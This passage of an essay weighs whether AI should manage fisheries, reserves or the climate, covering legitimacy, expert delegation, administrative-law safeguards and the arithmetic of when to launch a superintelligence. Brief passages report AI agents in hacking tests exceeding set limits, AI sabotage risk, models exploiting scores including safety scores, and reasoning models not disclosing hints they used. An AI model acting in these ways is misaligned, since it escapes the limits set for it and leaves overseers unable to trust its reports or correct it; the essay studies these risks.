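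These incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic's tests had faulty settings, so the incidents don't show that an agent managing a fishery would do anything similar. They are still a bad sign for AI controllers, because these agents went beyond the limits people had set.

Developers' own risk assessments have been more reassuring. In October 2025 Anthropic published its first report on whether one of its models might sabotage people's work. The company judged the risk of such sabotage leading to a catastrophe very low but not negligible, and METR broadly agreed. But the report covered a particular model in its existing uses. Its conclusion also rested partly on that model's limited abilities, and an AI capable of running the planet would not have the same limits.

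Anthropic also reported results in August 2026 from using AI to do alignment research. If AI can do much of this work, safety research has a better chance of keeping up with the systems it studies. The approach should work best where people can check the answer, such as whether a new test catches a fault researchers deliberately put into a model. Checking how a system would behave with power over a whole planet is much harder, because nobody can safely run that experiment. An AI that learns to exploit other scores might also learn to exploit safety scores.

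### Dangers that build up slowly

An AI could follow its instructions and still leave people worse off. The table shows how much must be delegated to an AI before each danger begins, and which safeguard best addresses it.

| Danger | Begins with AI as | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A badly stated goal | Adviser | People approve plans before anyone acts on them |
| False readings | Controller | Sensors that the AI cannot reach |
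| Lost human skill | Tool | Regular practice without the AI |
| The same error everywhere | Tool | Several systems that different teams build separately |
| Gradual disempowerment | Tool, once it replaces workers | Rights and powers that don't depend on being useful |
| Irreversible decisions | Adviser, if people follow it | Small trials and a waiting period |

People can lose a skill quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI in some of their colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera). Before AI was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

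A fisheries ministry could lose its skills in the same way. If its scientists stopped estimating cod stocks themselves, they would eventually be unable to tell when the AI was wrong. Ministers could still overrule it, but they would have no good basis for doing so. This would also undermine Russell's proposal, which relies on people being able to recognise a bad plan. Airlines keep pilots in practice with simulated emergencies, and a ministry could similarly have its scientists estimate some fish stocks each year without AI. That costs money, and after ten good years a finance minister may see it as waste.

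The shared failures that Schön and colleagues feared on farms could affect food reserves too. Suppose ten countries each use an AI to plan their grain reserves, and each AI has a 5 per cent chance of a serious mistake in any year. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five countries go wrong in the same year is about one in 16,000. If all ten use the same AI and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the chance that they all go wrong together is one in 20. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but a country that goes wrong alone can buy grain from the others.

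In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world. Using several AI systems would reduce the risk of such a widespread failure, though perhaps by less than it seems, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

People could gradually lose power without any AI making a mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the bargaining power they had from filling them. A firm or country that refused to replace people with AI would fall behind its competitors, so the process could continue even if most people disliked it.

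In a fishing town, for example, automated boats might replace the crews, and an AI might replace the local officials who knew the waters. The national government would then get its fish and tax revenue without needing anyone in the town. If the AI's plan ruined the beaches, the townspeople could complain, but they could no longer strike or refuse to carry out the plan.

States that live on oil money offer a partial comparison. Many depend little on taxes and largely ignore what their citizens want, although Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, is an exception. Pensioners are also evidence against a strict version of the argument. They do little paid work but have great political influence in most democracies because they vote. A defender of Kulveit could reply that the officials and police who uphold those votes are still people, and that AI could replace them too. The safeguard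 is to protect voting rights and keep enough human officials who could refuse an unlawful order, and to do both well before the need arises.

Irreversible decisions limit what any of these safeguards can achieve. Suppose a controller tried to help New Zealand's birds by wiping out the rats with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. If a few rats carrying it escaped on a ship, it might spread to countries where rats are native. People could switch off the controller, but the rats would still carry the gene drive. People could not quickly undo solar geoengineering either.

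Pérez-Ortiz wants people to agree in advance on the conditions for modifying or withdrawing an AI system. That is sensible for the software, but withdrawing the system can't bring back an extinct species. For decisions like the gene drive, it would be safer to require human approval, a trial on a remote island and several years of waiting. The delay could also do harm, because a reef that might be saved by bringing in heat-tolerant corals could die before the trial was over.

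## Who could rightly hand such power to an AI

Requiring human approval for an AI's plans assumes that somebody has the right to approve plans for everyone else. Even if engineers built a completely safe AI that managed fisheries, forests and emissions better than any government could, it might still have no right to rule. A surgeon may know better than her patient which operation he needs, but she needs his consent to operate. Philosophers call a government legitimate if it has the right to rule, and governing well is not enough to give it that right. If an AI ruler would wrong people even while protecting them, the fourth premise is doubtful.

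### Green authoritarianism

The idea of giving up democracy to save the environment is older than modern AI. In *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), the American political scientist William Ophuls took Hardin's tragedy of the commons to mean that people would not protect the environment through voluntary cooperation, so they needed a government with strong powers to coerce them. He compared the situation to a dangerous voyage, on which passengers should leave command to the few who know how to run the ship. He later emphasized self-restraint more but kept coercion as a fallback.

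Thirty years later, in *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy*, the physician Shearman and the philosopher Smith (2007) wanted to put scientists in command. Hulme (2025), in *Hulmes 2007 Book of the Year*, traces their plan to Plato, who thought philosophers should rule, and quotes their name for the scientists, "the new elite warrior leadership". But Shearman and Smith end their book by preferring a radical reform of democracy to authoritarian rule.

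Ostrom's villages and the poor environmental record of autocracies are both answers to Ophuls. An AI would avoid some of the faults of human autocrats, such as favoring friends in the coal industry. A believer could say this repairs the old argument, but it doesn't repair the comparison with a ship. Passengers choose a ship because it is going where they want to go, so they need only a captain who can get them there. The people of the world have not chosen a destination, and a captain can't choose one for them just by knowing the currents.

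### Can an emergency justify it?

Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, makes a more careful argument:

1. No government is legitimate unless it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. He calls this foundational legitimacy.
2. A government must normally also use its power in ways people find acceptable, which he calls contingent legitimacy. The standards change over time. Many people now expect democracy and individual rights, but they once expected a ruler of the right family or religion.
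3. In an emergency, safety and these standards can conflict. Safety then comes first, because people need to be alive and reasonably secure to enjoy any rights.
4. Climate change is such an emergency, or may soon become one.

Mittiga argues that in a climate emergency, a government might rightly restrict meat, censor climate denial or bar people with ties to the oil industry from office. He also imagines a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts" that could strike down laws that make the crisis worse. An AI could sit on such a court, or replace it. Mittiga means his argument as a warning to act before an emergency makes such powers legitimate. He would allow them only if nothing else would work, they had a reasonable chance of success, and they went no further than the emergency required.

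Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, reply that climate change is a crisis but not an emergency. Emergency powers are for sudden and temporary dangers that leave no time to pass a law. Governments have had time to pass climate laws and have often chosen not to, so using emergency powers to get around that choice means rejecting democracy. They also point to Germany's Weimar Republic, whose leaders issued emergency decrees so often that people were used to them by the time Hitler exploited the same powers in 1933.

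In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), Mittiga answers by imagining an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless countries start work now and continue for decades. It still seems right to call this an emergency, even though the danger isn't sudden and the work isn't temporary.

The asteroid example is a good reply to Lazar and Wallace's definition, but it doesn't help the case for an AI ruler. Mittiga's own limits would exclude such a ruler, because nobody could take its powers away once the emergency had passed. It is also unclear whether authoritarian powers would have a reasonable chance of success. In 2021 Mittiga wrote that various authoritarian regimes had succeeded with strict climate policies. In 2025 he denied having claimed that autocracies do better, and said that the few existing studies show no clear advantage for any type of government.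 Lazar and Wallace add that one country's emergency rule could hardly be necessary to protect the climate unless the other major emitters adopted it too.

Mittiga would now prefer citizens' assemblies that are chosen by lot and have the legal power to decide on climate policy. AI could help such an assembly find common ground, as the Habermas Machine did for small groups, while leaving the decision to the assembly.

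### The Green Leviathan

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that life without a strong state would be a war of all against all, so people are better off obeying a ruler with absolute power. *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (Coeckelbergh, 2021) considers whether the climate crisis justifies a worldwide version of this ruler, with AI in charge. The argument for it is that people won't restrain themselves and states can't restrain one another, so only an authority above them all can prevent disaster.

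Coeckelbergh's book begins with a story, which Ritter (2022) retells in his review, *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*. An eco-terrorist leaves prison after twenty years and is delighted to find the world green again. Then he discovers that smart technology controls and manipulates everyone's behaviour, so he is still not free. In a later essay, *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, Coeckelbergh (2023) compares the AI to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks freedom is a burden that the Church should lift from people.

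A softer version of the Leviathan would nudge people instead of giving them orders. A canteen, for example, might list the vegetarian dish first but still sell beef. Coeckelbergh accepts that some nudging may be necessary but objects that it bypasses people's ability to reason and decide. The objection is stronger for an AI that has data on each person's habits and can tailor every menu, advert and search result to that person.

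He rejects the Leviathan, but he also thinks that leaving people alone would let the climate get worse. He proposes a wider idea of freedom, based on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. On this view, people are free to the extent that they can actually live a good life, which includes living a long time and taking part in politics. A tax on flights leaves travellers with less money to spend as they like, but if it helps prevent a drought, it may leave a farmer freer than before.

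The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who think they know what people really want can bully them and call it freedom. Coeckelbergh partly avoids this danger by including political participation among the things people must be able to do, so his idea permits strict environmental laws but not an AI that nobody can overrule.

Ritter doubts that strong, democratic institutions with worldwide reach are possible. A follower of Hobbes could then argue that the Leviathan is the only option left. But Hobbes's argument works only if the alternative is about as bad as a war of all against all, and nobody has shown that 2.8°C of warming would lead to that.

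### Decisions that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher considered a less dramatic possibility, in which algorithms gradually take over public decisions because they make better ones. He thought this "algocracy" threatened legitimacy even when the results were good, because people should be able to take part in public decisions and understand the reasons for them. Suppose an AI closes a fishery after weighing ten thousand measurements in a way no person can follow. The closure may be right, but the fishing crews can't check the reasoning or argue against it.

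Danaher considered two responses to algorithmic decision-making. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of such decisions, but they would lose the benefits. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for example by having people review the results, but the reviewers may not be able to keep up. He doubted that either response would work without giving up other things people value.

Henrik Skaug Sætra defended rule by AI in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). He assumed that the AI would design policy better than people, and considered objections such as loss of participation, lack of transparency and the fact that machines are not moral beings. He concluded that none was decisive, provided that people controlled society's basic goals and could check the AI and manage without it. Some of the objections, such as lack of transparency, also apply to existing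 governments, since few voters could explain how their country sets its electricity prices.

Sætra's AI is a controller rather than a ruler, so his position is closer to Danaher's than the word "technocracy" suggests. The main difference is that Sætra thinks people can choose the goals and leave the rest to the machine. But choosing the goals is hard, so this division of labor may not work well.

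### Dividing a carbon budget

Suppose the world consists of three countries that have agreed on a limit to warming. Scientists calculate that the three can emit another 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between them. They now emit 4 billion tonnes a year, so this budget would last ten years. The table shows two ways to divide it.

| | Rich country | Middle-income country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
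| Population | 200 million | 300 million | 500 million |
| Yearly emissions (billion tonnes) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Share by population (billion tonnes)** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Years it would last at today's rate | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| **Share by present emissions (billion tonnes)** | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Years it would last at today's rate | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The poor country will want to divide the budget by population, because everyone has an equal claim to the air. Dividing it by present emissions would give each person in the rich country 100 tonnes and each person in the poor country 10, which rewards the rich country for having polluted more. The rich country will answer that its people depend on power stations and heating systems they can't replace in four years.

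The poor country might then ask to count past emissions too. If the rich country has emitted 60 billion tonnes, the middle-income country 20 billion and the poor country none, the total to divide is 120 billion. The rich country's share by population is 24 billion. It has already emitted 36 billion more than that, so it would have to pay the others for every further tonne.

If the countries could trade their allowances, an AI could be very useful for finding the cheapest places to cut emissions, which might be the same however the countries divided the budget. But the rich country gets 12 billion tonnes more under one division than under the other. At $50 a tonne, that is worth $600 billion, and no forecast can settle who should have the money. The size of the budget also depends on whether people choose a 66 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of staying within the limit, as Lazar and Wallace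 point out, and a higher chance means a smaller budget.

Sætra could reply that people should choose the division and the AI should carry it out. That is reasonable, but people would still have to settle the kind of dispute that the negotiators at Antalya failed to resolve.

### Central banks and expert agencies

Democracies already delegate important decisions to unelected experts. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet an inflation target chosen by the government, now 2 per cent. Politicians gave up control of rates partly because cutting them before an election can win votes, while the inflation comes later. Fisheries ministers have a similar incentive to set this year's quota too high.

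Delegation can also help with long-term planning. *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?* (Wallace, 2025) reports that the political scientist Thea Riofrancos thinks state planning like that behind China's energy transition may be hard to reconcile with regular elections. A country could combine the two by delegating to an agency whose goal stays the same when the government changes.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for this kind of delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). Among other things, legislators should be able to state the goal clearly, and the agency should not make big choices about who gains and who loses. Keeping a cod stock above a certain size meets both conditions, but dividing a carbon budget fails the second. Even central banks don't fully meet that condition. When they bought bonds after the 2008 financial crisis, they raised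 the price of shares and houses, which helped people who already owned them.

The power to dismiss an expert can also do harm. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. Their successor cut rates while prices were rising, and official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022. A government could switch off a good AI controller for equally bad reasons. It could guard against this by making dismissal slow, perhaps by requiring a two-thirds vote, but if no one could dismiss the controller, it would be a ruler.

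### Lessons from administrative law

American law has dealt with similar problems for a century, because Congress creates agencies that know far more about their subjects than Congress or the courts do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on this experience to discuss using AI to govern AI, such as an AI that proposes when developers must evaluate their systems for risks. Much of his reasoning carries over to planetary systems, because an AI managing them would also know more than its overseers and might pursue aims they didn't intend.

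The table applies these rules to an AI that sets a cod quota. All but the last come from Caputo.

| Rule | For an American agency | For an AI that sets a cod quota |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mandate | Congress must give a principle to guide the agency | Ministers set a minimum stock and the range of quotas allowed |
| Major questions | The agency needs explicit permission from Congress | Ministers decide how to divide the quota among countries |
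| Reasons | The agency must give its true reasons and consider the evidence | The AI publishes its data and explains why it rejected other quotas |
| Public comment | People can object before a rule takes effect | Crews get a month to object, and the AI must answer them |
| Review | Courts check that the agency followed the rules | An independent panel can suspend the quota |
| Revocation | Congress can change or repeal the law that gives the agency its powers | Ministers can change the mandate or switch the AI off |

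These rules partly answer Danaher, because a court that can't judge whether an agency's decision was the best one can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Likewise, an AI that manages a sea should not decide how far its own mandate extends.

Two of the rules would be harder to apply to an AI. The first is the duty to give true reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, and Caputo hopes that with better ways of examining a model's workings, we could eventually learn more about its reasons than we can about an official's.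 Until then, an AI's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

The second is public comment, which is easy to fake. When an American agency consulted the public on internet regulation in 2017, it received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make it much easier to write millions of comments that all look different.

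The biggest difference is that American agencies answer to a legislature and courts with authority over the whole country, while no institution has that authority over the whole world. A group of countries could apply these rules to a shared sea, because their ministers can act as the legislature. An AI that managed the climate would first need somebody with the authority to write its mandate.

### Who would make countries obey?

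Suppose an AI calculates that India should close its coal plants by 2040, and India refuses. Without enforcement power, the AI can do no more than a treaty body.

If a country or company enforces the AI's decisions, other countries will reasonably see them as the decisions of that country or company. Coeckelbergh, drawing on Marx, notes that the people who own AI and the data it needs already have power over those who don't. Oil companies would also have a strong reason to influence the system. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) argues that interests tied to fossil fuels can capture climate policy in both democracies and autocracies. Lazar and Wallace argue that even if the right person became dictator, others would immediately try to seize power. Rivals could likewise fight over who sets the AI's goals.

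The remaining possibility is an AI with enough force of its own to overrule every state, which would be a world government. Bostrom gave the best-known argument for something like a world government in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he did not propose that an AI should run it. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home, and only one person in ten million wanted to use one, that would still be 800 people. Bostrom thought the world could survive such an invention only with very effective policing, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone, which AI would help monitor.

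In one of Bostrom's examples, burning fossil fuels causes 15 or 20°C of warming. No single polluter could destroy civilisation, but all of them together could, so people would need a way to make every state cut its emissions. Bostrom did not claim to have shown that any possible technology would destroy civilisation by default, and he acknowledged that a world government could become oppressive. His argument would support a world government if the alternative were almost certain ruin, but the evidence about climate change doesn't show that.

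*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised this way of thinking for treating dangerous technology as almost unstoppable while seriously considering worldwide surveillance. If a black ball is most likely to come from a few laboratories, watching those laboratories would be simpler than watching everyone. *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, had already described the main danger of a world government. Totalitarian states have often become less repressive after a leader died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao, and their citizens could see that people lived better elsewhere. Under a world government, citizens would have no other country to compare with their own, and an AI ruler would never have to die.

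Universal consent would be the strongest basis for an AI ruler, but it would not last. If every adult voted for one tomorrow, about 130 million people who had no say would be born in the following year, and all the voters would be dead in a little over a century. People born later could withdraw their grandparents' consent to an AI controller, but not to an AI ruler.

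## Weighing the danger of waiting against the danger of building

A superintelligence that only gave advice and designed inventions, without ruling, could still make nuclear war or a ruined climate less likely. But building it would also be dangerous, so the fourth premise depends on whether building is more dangerous than waiting. It also depends on timing, because a launch that is too risky today might be safe enough in twenty years.

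### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks, which people face for as long as a situation lasts, from step risks, which they take once. A family living below a cracked dam faces a state risk, because every extra night adds to the chance that the dam bursts while they are there. If the only way out is an icy mountain road, the drive is a step risk. The family takes it once, whether they leave tonight or next week, but the drive will be safer if the ice melts first.

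Nuclear war and most natural dangers are state risks, which grow the longer we are exposed to them. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Building superintelligence is mainly a step risk, where the danger comes from the transition itself. If the first such system is badly misaligned, people may never regain control, but if it is well aligned, the worst of the danger is over. Some of AI's dangers are state risks too, such as gradual disempowerment, which would continue for as long as AI did most of the work.

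Other things being equal, people should get out of a state risk quickly. No such general rule applies to a step risk, because the best time to take the step depends on whether it gets safer with time.

### How long to wait

Let *s*₀ be the chance that launching a superintelligence today would destroy humanity, and *s*ₜ the chance after *T* more years of safety research. Let *h* be the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. If a successful launch ends all the other dangers, the chance of survival is:

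- 1 − *s*₀ if people launch now
- (1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − *s*ₜ) if they wait *T* years

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten years of research would lower the launch risk from 10 to 5 per cent. Launching now gives a 90 per cent chance of survival. Waiting would give 95 per cent if nothing else could go wrong in the meantime. If *h* is the annual background risk, the two options have equal chances when (1 − *h*)^10 is 0.90/0.95, which makes *h* about 0.54 per cent a year, or 42 per cent a century. Launching now is better than waiting ten years only if the background risk is higher than that.

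Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are far lower. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together these risks come to about 0.003 per cent a year. At that rate, they would lower the chance of survival by 0.03 percentage points over a ten-year wait, while waiting would raise it by 5 points.

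Ten years may not be the best length of time to wait, though. If the launch risk halves every decade, people should keep waiting as long as another year of research reduces that risk by more than the year adds in background risk.

| Yearly background risk | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 79 years | 0.04% |
| 0.03% | 45 years | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 28 years | 1.4% |
| 0.54% | 5 years | 7% |
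| 1% | None | 10% |

At 0.54 per cent, waiting ten years is no better than launching now, but waiting five is slightly better than either. The long waits at the top of the table are unrealistic because researchers usually solve the easiest problems first, so the risk would probably stop halving well before those waits ended.

### What would change the answer

Ord's three figures leave out engineered pandemics, which many people who study these risks fear more than war or warming. If they had, say, a 3 per cent chance of ending humanity this century, the background risk would rise roughly elevenfold, to a little over 0.03 per cent a year. In the example, that is still far too low to justify launching now, but it shortens the best wait to about 44 years. AI might make this danger worse by helping people design pathogens, and the background risk would then rise while people waited, unless they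 controlled access to existing AI systems.

If research brought no extra safety, waiting would only add background risk, and launching now would be better than launching later. It still might not be better than never launching, because at 0.003 per cent a year, the background risk takes about 3,500 years to add up to 10 per cent.

A successful launch might also remove only part of the background risk. For example, an aligned superintelligence that only gave advice could not make Russia or the United States disarm. If it removed half of the background risk, a year's delay would add half as much avoidable risk, and the break-even point would rise from 0.54 to about 1.1 per cent a year. If AI brought new state risks larger than the ones it removed, no background risk would be high enough to justify the launch.

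The formula also treats humanity as one decision-maker. A government that saw a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own country's destruction would be above the break-even point and might prefer to launch at once, although people everywhere would share the risk. As in the public goods game, one player can put its own interest ahead of a shared good, in this case safety.

### What the numbers rest on

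The result depends even more on the launch risk than on the background risk. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide ban, think disaster is almost certain. If ten years of research lowered the launch risk from 95 to 90 per cent, waiting would be better unless the background risk exceeded 6.7 per cent a year. But if the launch risk fell from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, the break-even point would be only 0.005 per cent a year, not much above Ord's total for war and the environment. Even a gloomy view of the climate therefore doesn't justify launching soon without great confidence in AI.

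Of these figures, only those for natural risks rest on good evidence. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of destroying humanity in any year, based on the long record of such events and on how long other mammal species have lasted. No comparable record exists for nuclear weapons or superintelligence, so Ord's figures for them are informed guesses.

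Debate hasn't settled the matter either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and forecasters with strong track records spent months trying to persuade one another, but the experts remained much more worried about AI than the forecasters. The two groups have also disagreed about nuclear war, where their median estimates differed fivefold. A good record at forecasting elections may not help much with predicting a danger that has never happened, and no one could check a forecast of human extinction that came true.

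A high background risk can also weaken the case for using AI to reduce it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism tends to make reducing existential risk look less valuable. If humanity has a 20 per cent chance of dying out each century, it can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1 per cent, removing it raises the expectation from 99 to 100. Either way, humanity gains one century, because the same danger returns in the next. Someone who thinks the world is very dangerous and that AI is worth a large risk must therefore also think that AI would keep the world safe permanently.

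### Harm short of extinction

Bostrom's early paper *Existential Risks* (2002) called even the world wars "mere ripples" in the life of humanity as a whole. Many people find that monstrous. Five billion people could starve after a nuclear war without humanity dying out, and the reefs could die without killing most of the people who depend on them. A formula that counts only extinction gives these losses no weight.

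One way to include lesser disasters is to count them as if they were extinction. The median expert put the chance of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people at roughly 0.25 per cent a year, which is less than half the break-even point. Adding famines and regional collapses could push the total above that point. But AI could also kill many millions without killing everyone, so those disasters have to be counted the same way. If that doubled the launch risk, so that ten years of research lowered it from 20 to 10 per cent, the break-even point would rise to about 1.2 per cent a year.

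Much ecological harm is already happening, and a species that dies out during the wait is lost even if the launch goes well. With Ord's figures and a launch risk that falls from 10 to 5 per cent, launching now would be better only if each year of delay permanently destroyed about half a per cent of everything worth having in the future, and if AI would have prevented that loss. Someone who cares about reefs above all might judge the loss to be that large. For most other people, the loss of nature is a strong reason to protect it now by ordinary means, but only a weak reason to take a 10 per cent chance of human extinction.

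### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a very different answer by considering only the interests of existing people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, about 0.07 per cent a year, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent (1 − 40/60).

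Bostrom then allows for waiting, and concludes that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is how fast research reduces the launch risk. If the risk halves every decade, *r* is about 6.9 per cent and the threshold is 26 per cent. People would then launch immediately if the risk started at 10 per cent, and wait just under ten years if it started at 50 per cent.

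For the same 10 per cent risk and the same rate of progress, the earlier formula gave a wait of 79 years. Almost all of the difference comes from the danger of a year's delay, which is a 0.003 per cent chance that humanity ends in the earlier formula and a 2.5 per cent chance that a given person dies in the later one.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the wait, and expecting life to be much better afterwards shortens it. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system, so in many of his cases it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could backfire if some countries cheated, or if chips kept improving and AI advanced in one dangerous leap when the pause ended.

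The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although living people care about them. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also wants at least a solid majority of the world's people to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

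Häggström's figure is a guess, since he cites no survey. But Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he accounts for this by valuing each extra year less than the one before, the best waits get longer, but not enough to overturn his conclusions. The point about future generations is stronger. Bostrom left them for later work, and including them could reverse the result, because extinction would also prevent all of their lives. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

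The paper also has little bearing on ecological collapse. Disease and old age cause most deaths, so if every environmental danger disappeared tomorrow, Bostrom's figures would hardly change. His argument supports building superintelligence to save people from ageing rather than to save the planet. It would also weaken if medicine found another way to slow ageing. In one of his examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could then spend 50 years making AI safe and face about the same risk of dying as they would over ten years today.

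Someone who wants superintelligence for its wealth should accept even less risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose each doubling of income brings half as much satisfaction as the one before. All the later doublings together then add only as much as the first, so a person who is already comfortable would gain little from more wealth but could lose everything. In cases like this, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

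### Whether faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for speed in a way that counts future generations. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If a civilisation faces a risk of 0.2 per cent a year for 50 years before it develops the technology to make itself safe, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving that period. If progress were twice as fast, the period would last 25 years and the chance of survival would rise to about 95 per cent. If progress stopped halfway through, the risk would continue until disaster struck.

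Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that people spend more on safety as they get richer. Someone who is already well off loses little by giving up some consumption, and has a better life to protect. Risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, much as some economists think pollution does when countries develop. In their numerical example, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 per cent to a little under 66 per cent. That would be a huge benefit if the leap itself carried no risk, but a launch risk of 2 per cent would more than cancel it.

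The argument doesn't easily apply to a step risk. If doubling the pace of research doubles the yearly danger, the total danger stays the same, because the research takes half as long. If it triples the yearly danger, the total rises by half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress could raise or lower risks of this kind. Their main result also concerns speeding up all technology together. Speeding up AI alone could be much worse, just as the world would be less safe if genetic engineering advanced much faster than vaccines.

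Their calculations of how safety spending responds to growth also assume that governments make the best trade-off between consumption and safety. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cited the researcher Carl Shulman's criticism that an earlier version of the paper treated policy on these risks as a single choice by the whole world. Countries that can't agree on carbon emissions are unlikely to make that choice well. The authors acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

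In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. This is a good argument against halting all progress, since a world that stopped today would keep its nuclear weapons and coal plants, but it doesn't justify hurrying the most dangerous step.

### The deadlines of 2030 and 2035

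Climate policy seems to leave no time for a long wait, since UNEP's most ambitious pathway requires steep cuts in emissions by 2030 and 2035. If Hassabis's latest forecast is right, AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, too late to make much difference by 2030 even if it works perfectly from its first day.

The 2035 deadline is only a little easier to meet. A superintelligence might design a clean cement plant in an afternoon, but people would still need years to build thousands of them, as they have with solar farms. By 2035, AI could probably help most by getting more out of existing power grids and buildings, which specialised systems can already do.

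A superintelligence might direct robots and build factories far faster than people can. But people would have to give it control of mines, power stations and construction sites while it was new and barely tested, when they knew least about whether it was safe. A fixed deadline would also tempt them to skip the tests.

Waiting would also do less harm to the climate than the deadlines suggest. Even if a launch would end all emissions overnight, delaying it by ten years would add only about 0.2°C to peak warming, based on UNEP's estimate for today's rate of emissions. That would do serious harm, and the harm might be disproportionate if an ice sheet is close to its tipping point. But nobody has shown that an extra 0.2°C would bring down civilisation, and governments could cut emissions in the meantime.

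### Using tools while waiting

People can benefit from AI without launching a superintelligence, as they already do with weather forecasts, methane alerts and cooling controllers. AI tools can also reduce the background risk. For example, AI could help search sewage for signs of a new pandemic, and an early warning would be useful whether or not anyone built a superintelligence. If tools like this halved the background risk, each year of waiting would be half as dangerous.

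Delaying superintelligence while keeping specialised AI tools would be hard. The same companies often develop general and specialised systems on the same kinds of chips, and general language models are now good enough at mathematics and programming to help build the specialised ones. A strict limit on general AI could therefore slow some research on batteries or fusion. The specialised tools also carry risks, such as being used to find the submarines that nuclear powers rely on to deter an attack.

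Bostrom fears that clumsy rules would delay useful applications without reducing the real danger. Governments could avoid some of this by regulating systems according to what they can do. A methane detector that can't write programs, make plans or copy itself needs an accuracy check, while a general agent that can do all three needs much stricter tests before it runs a power grid.
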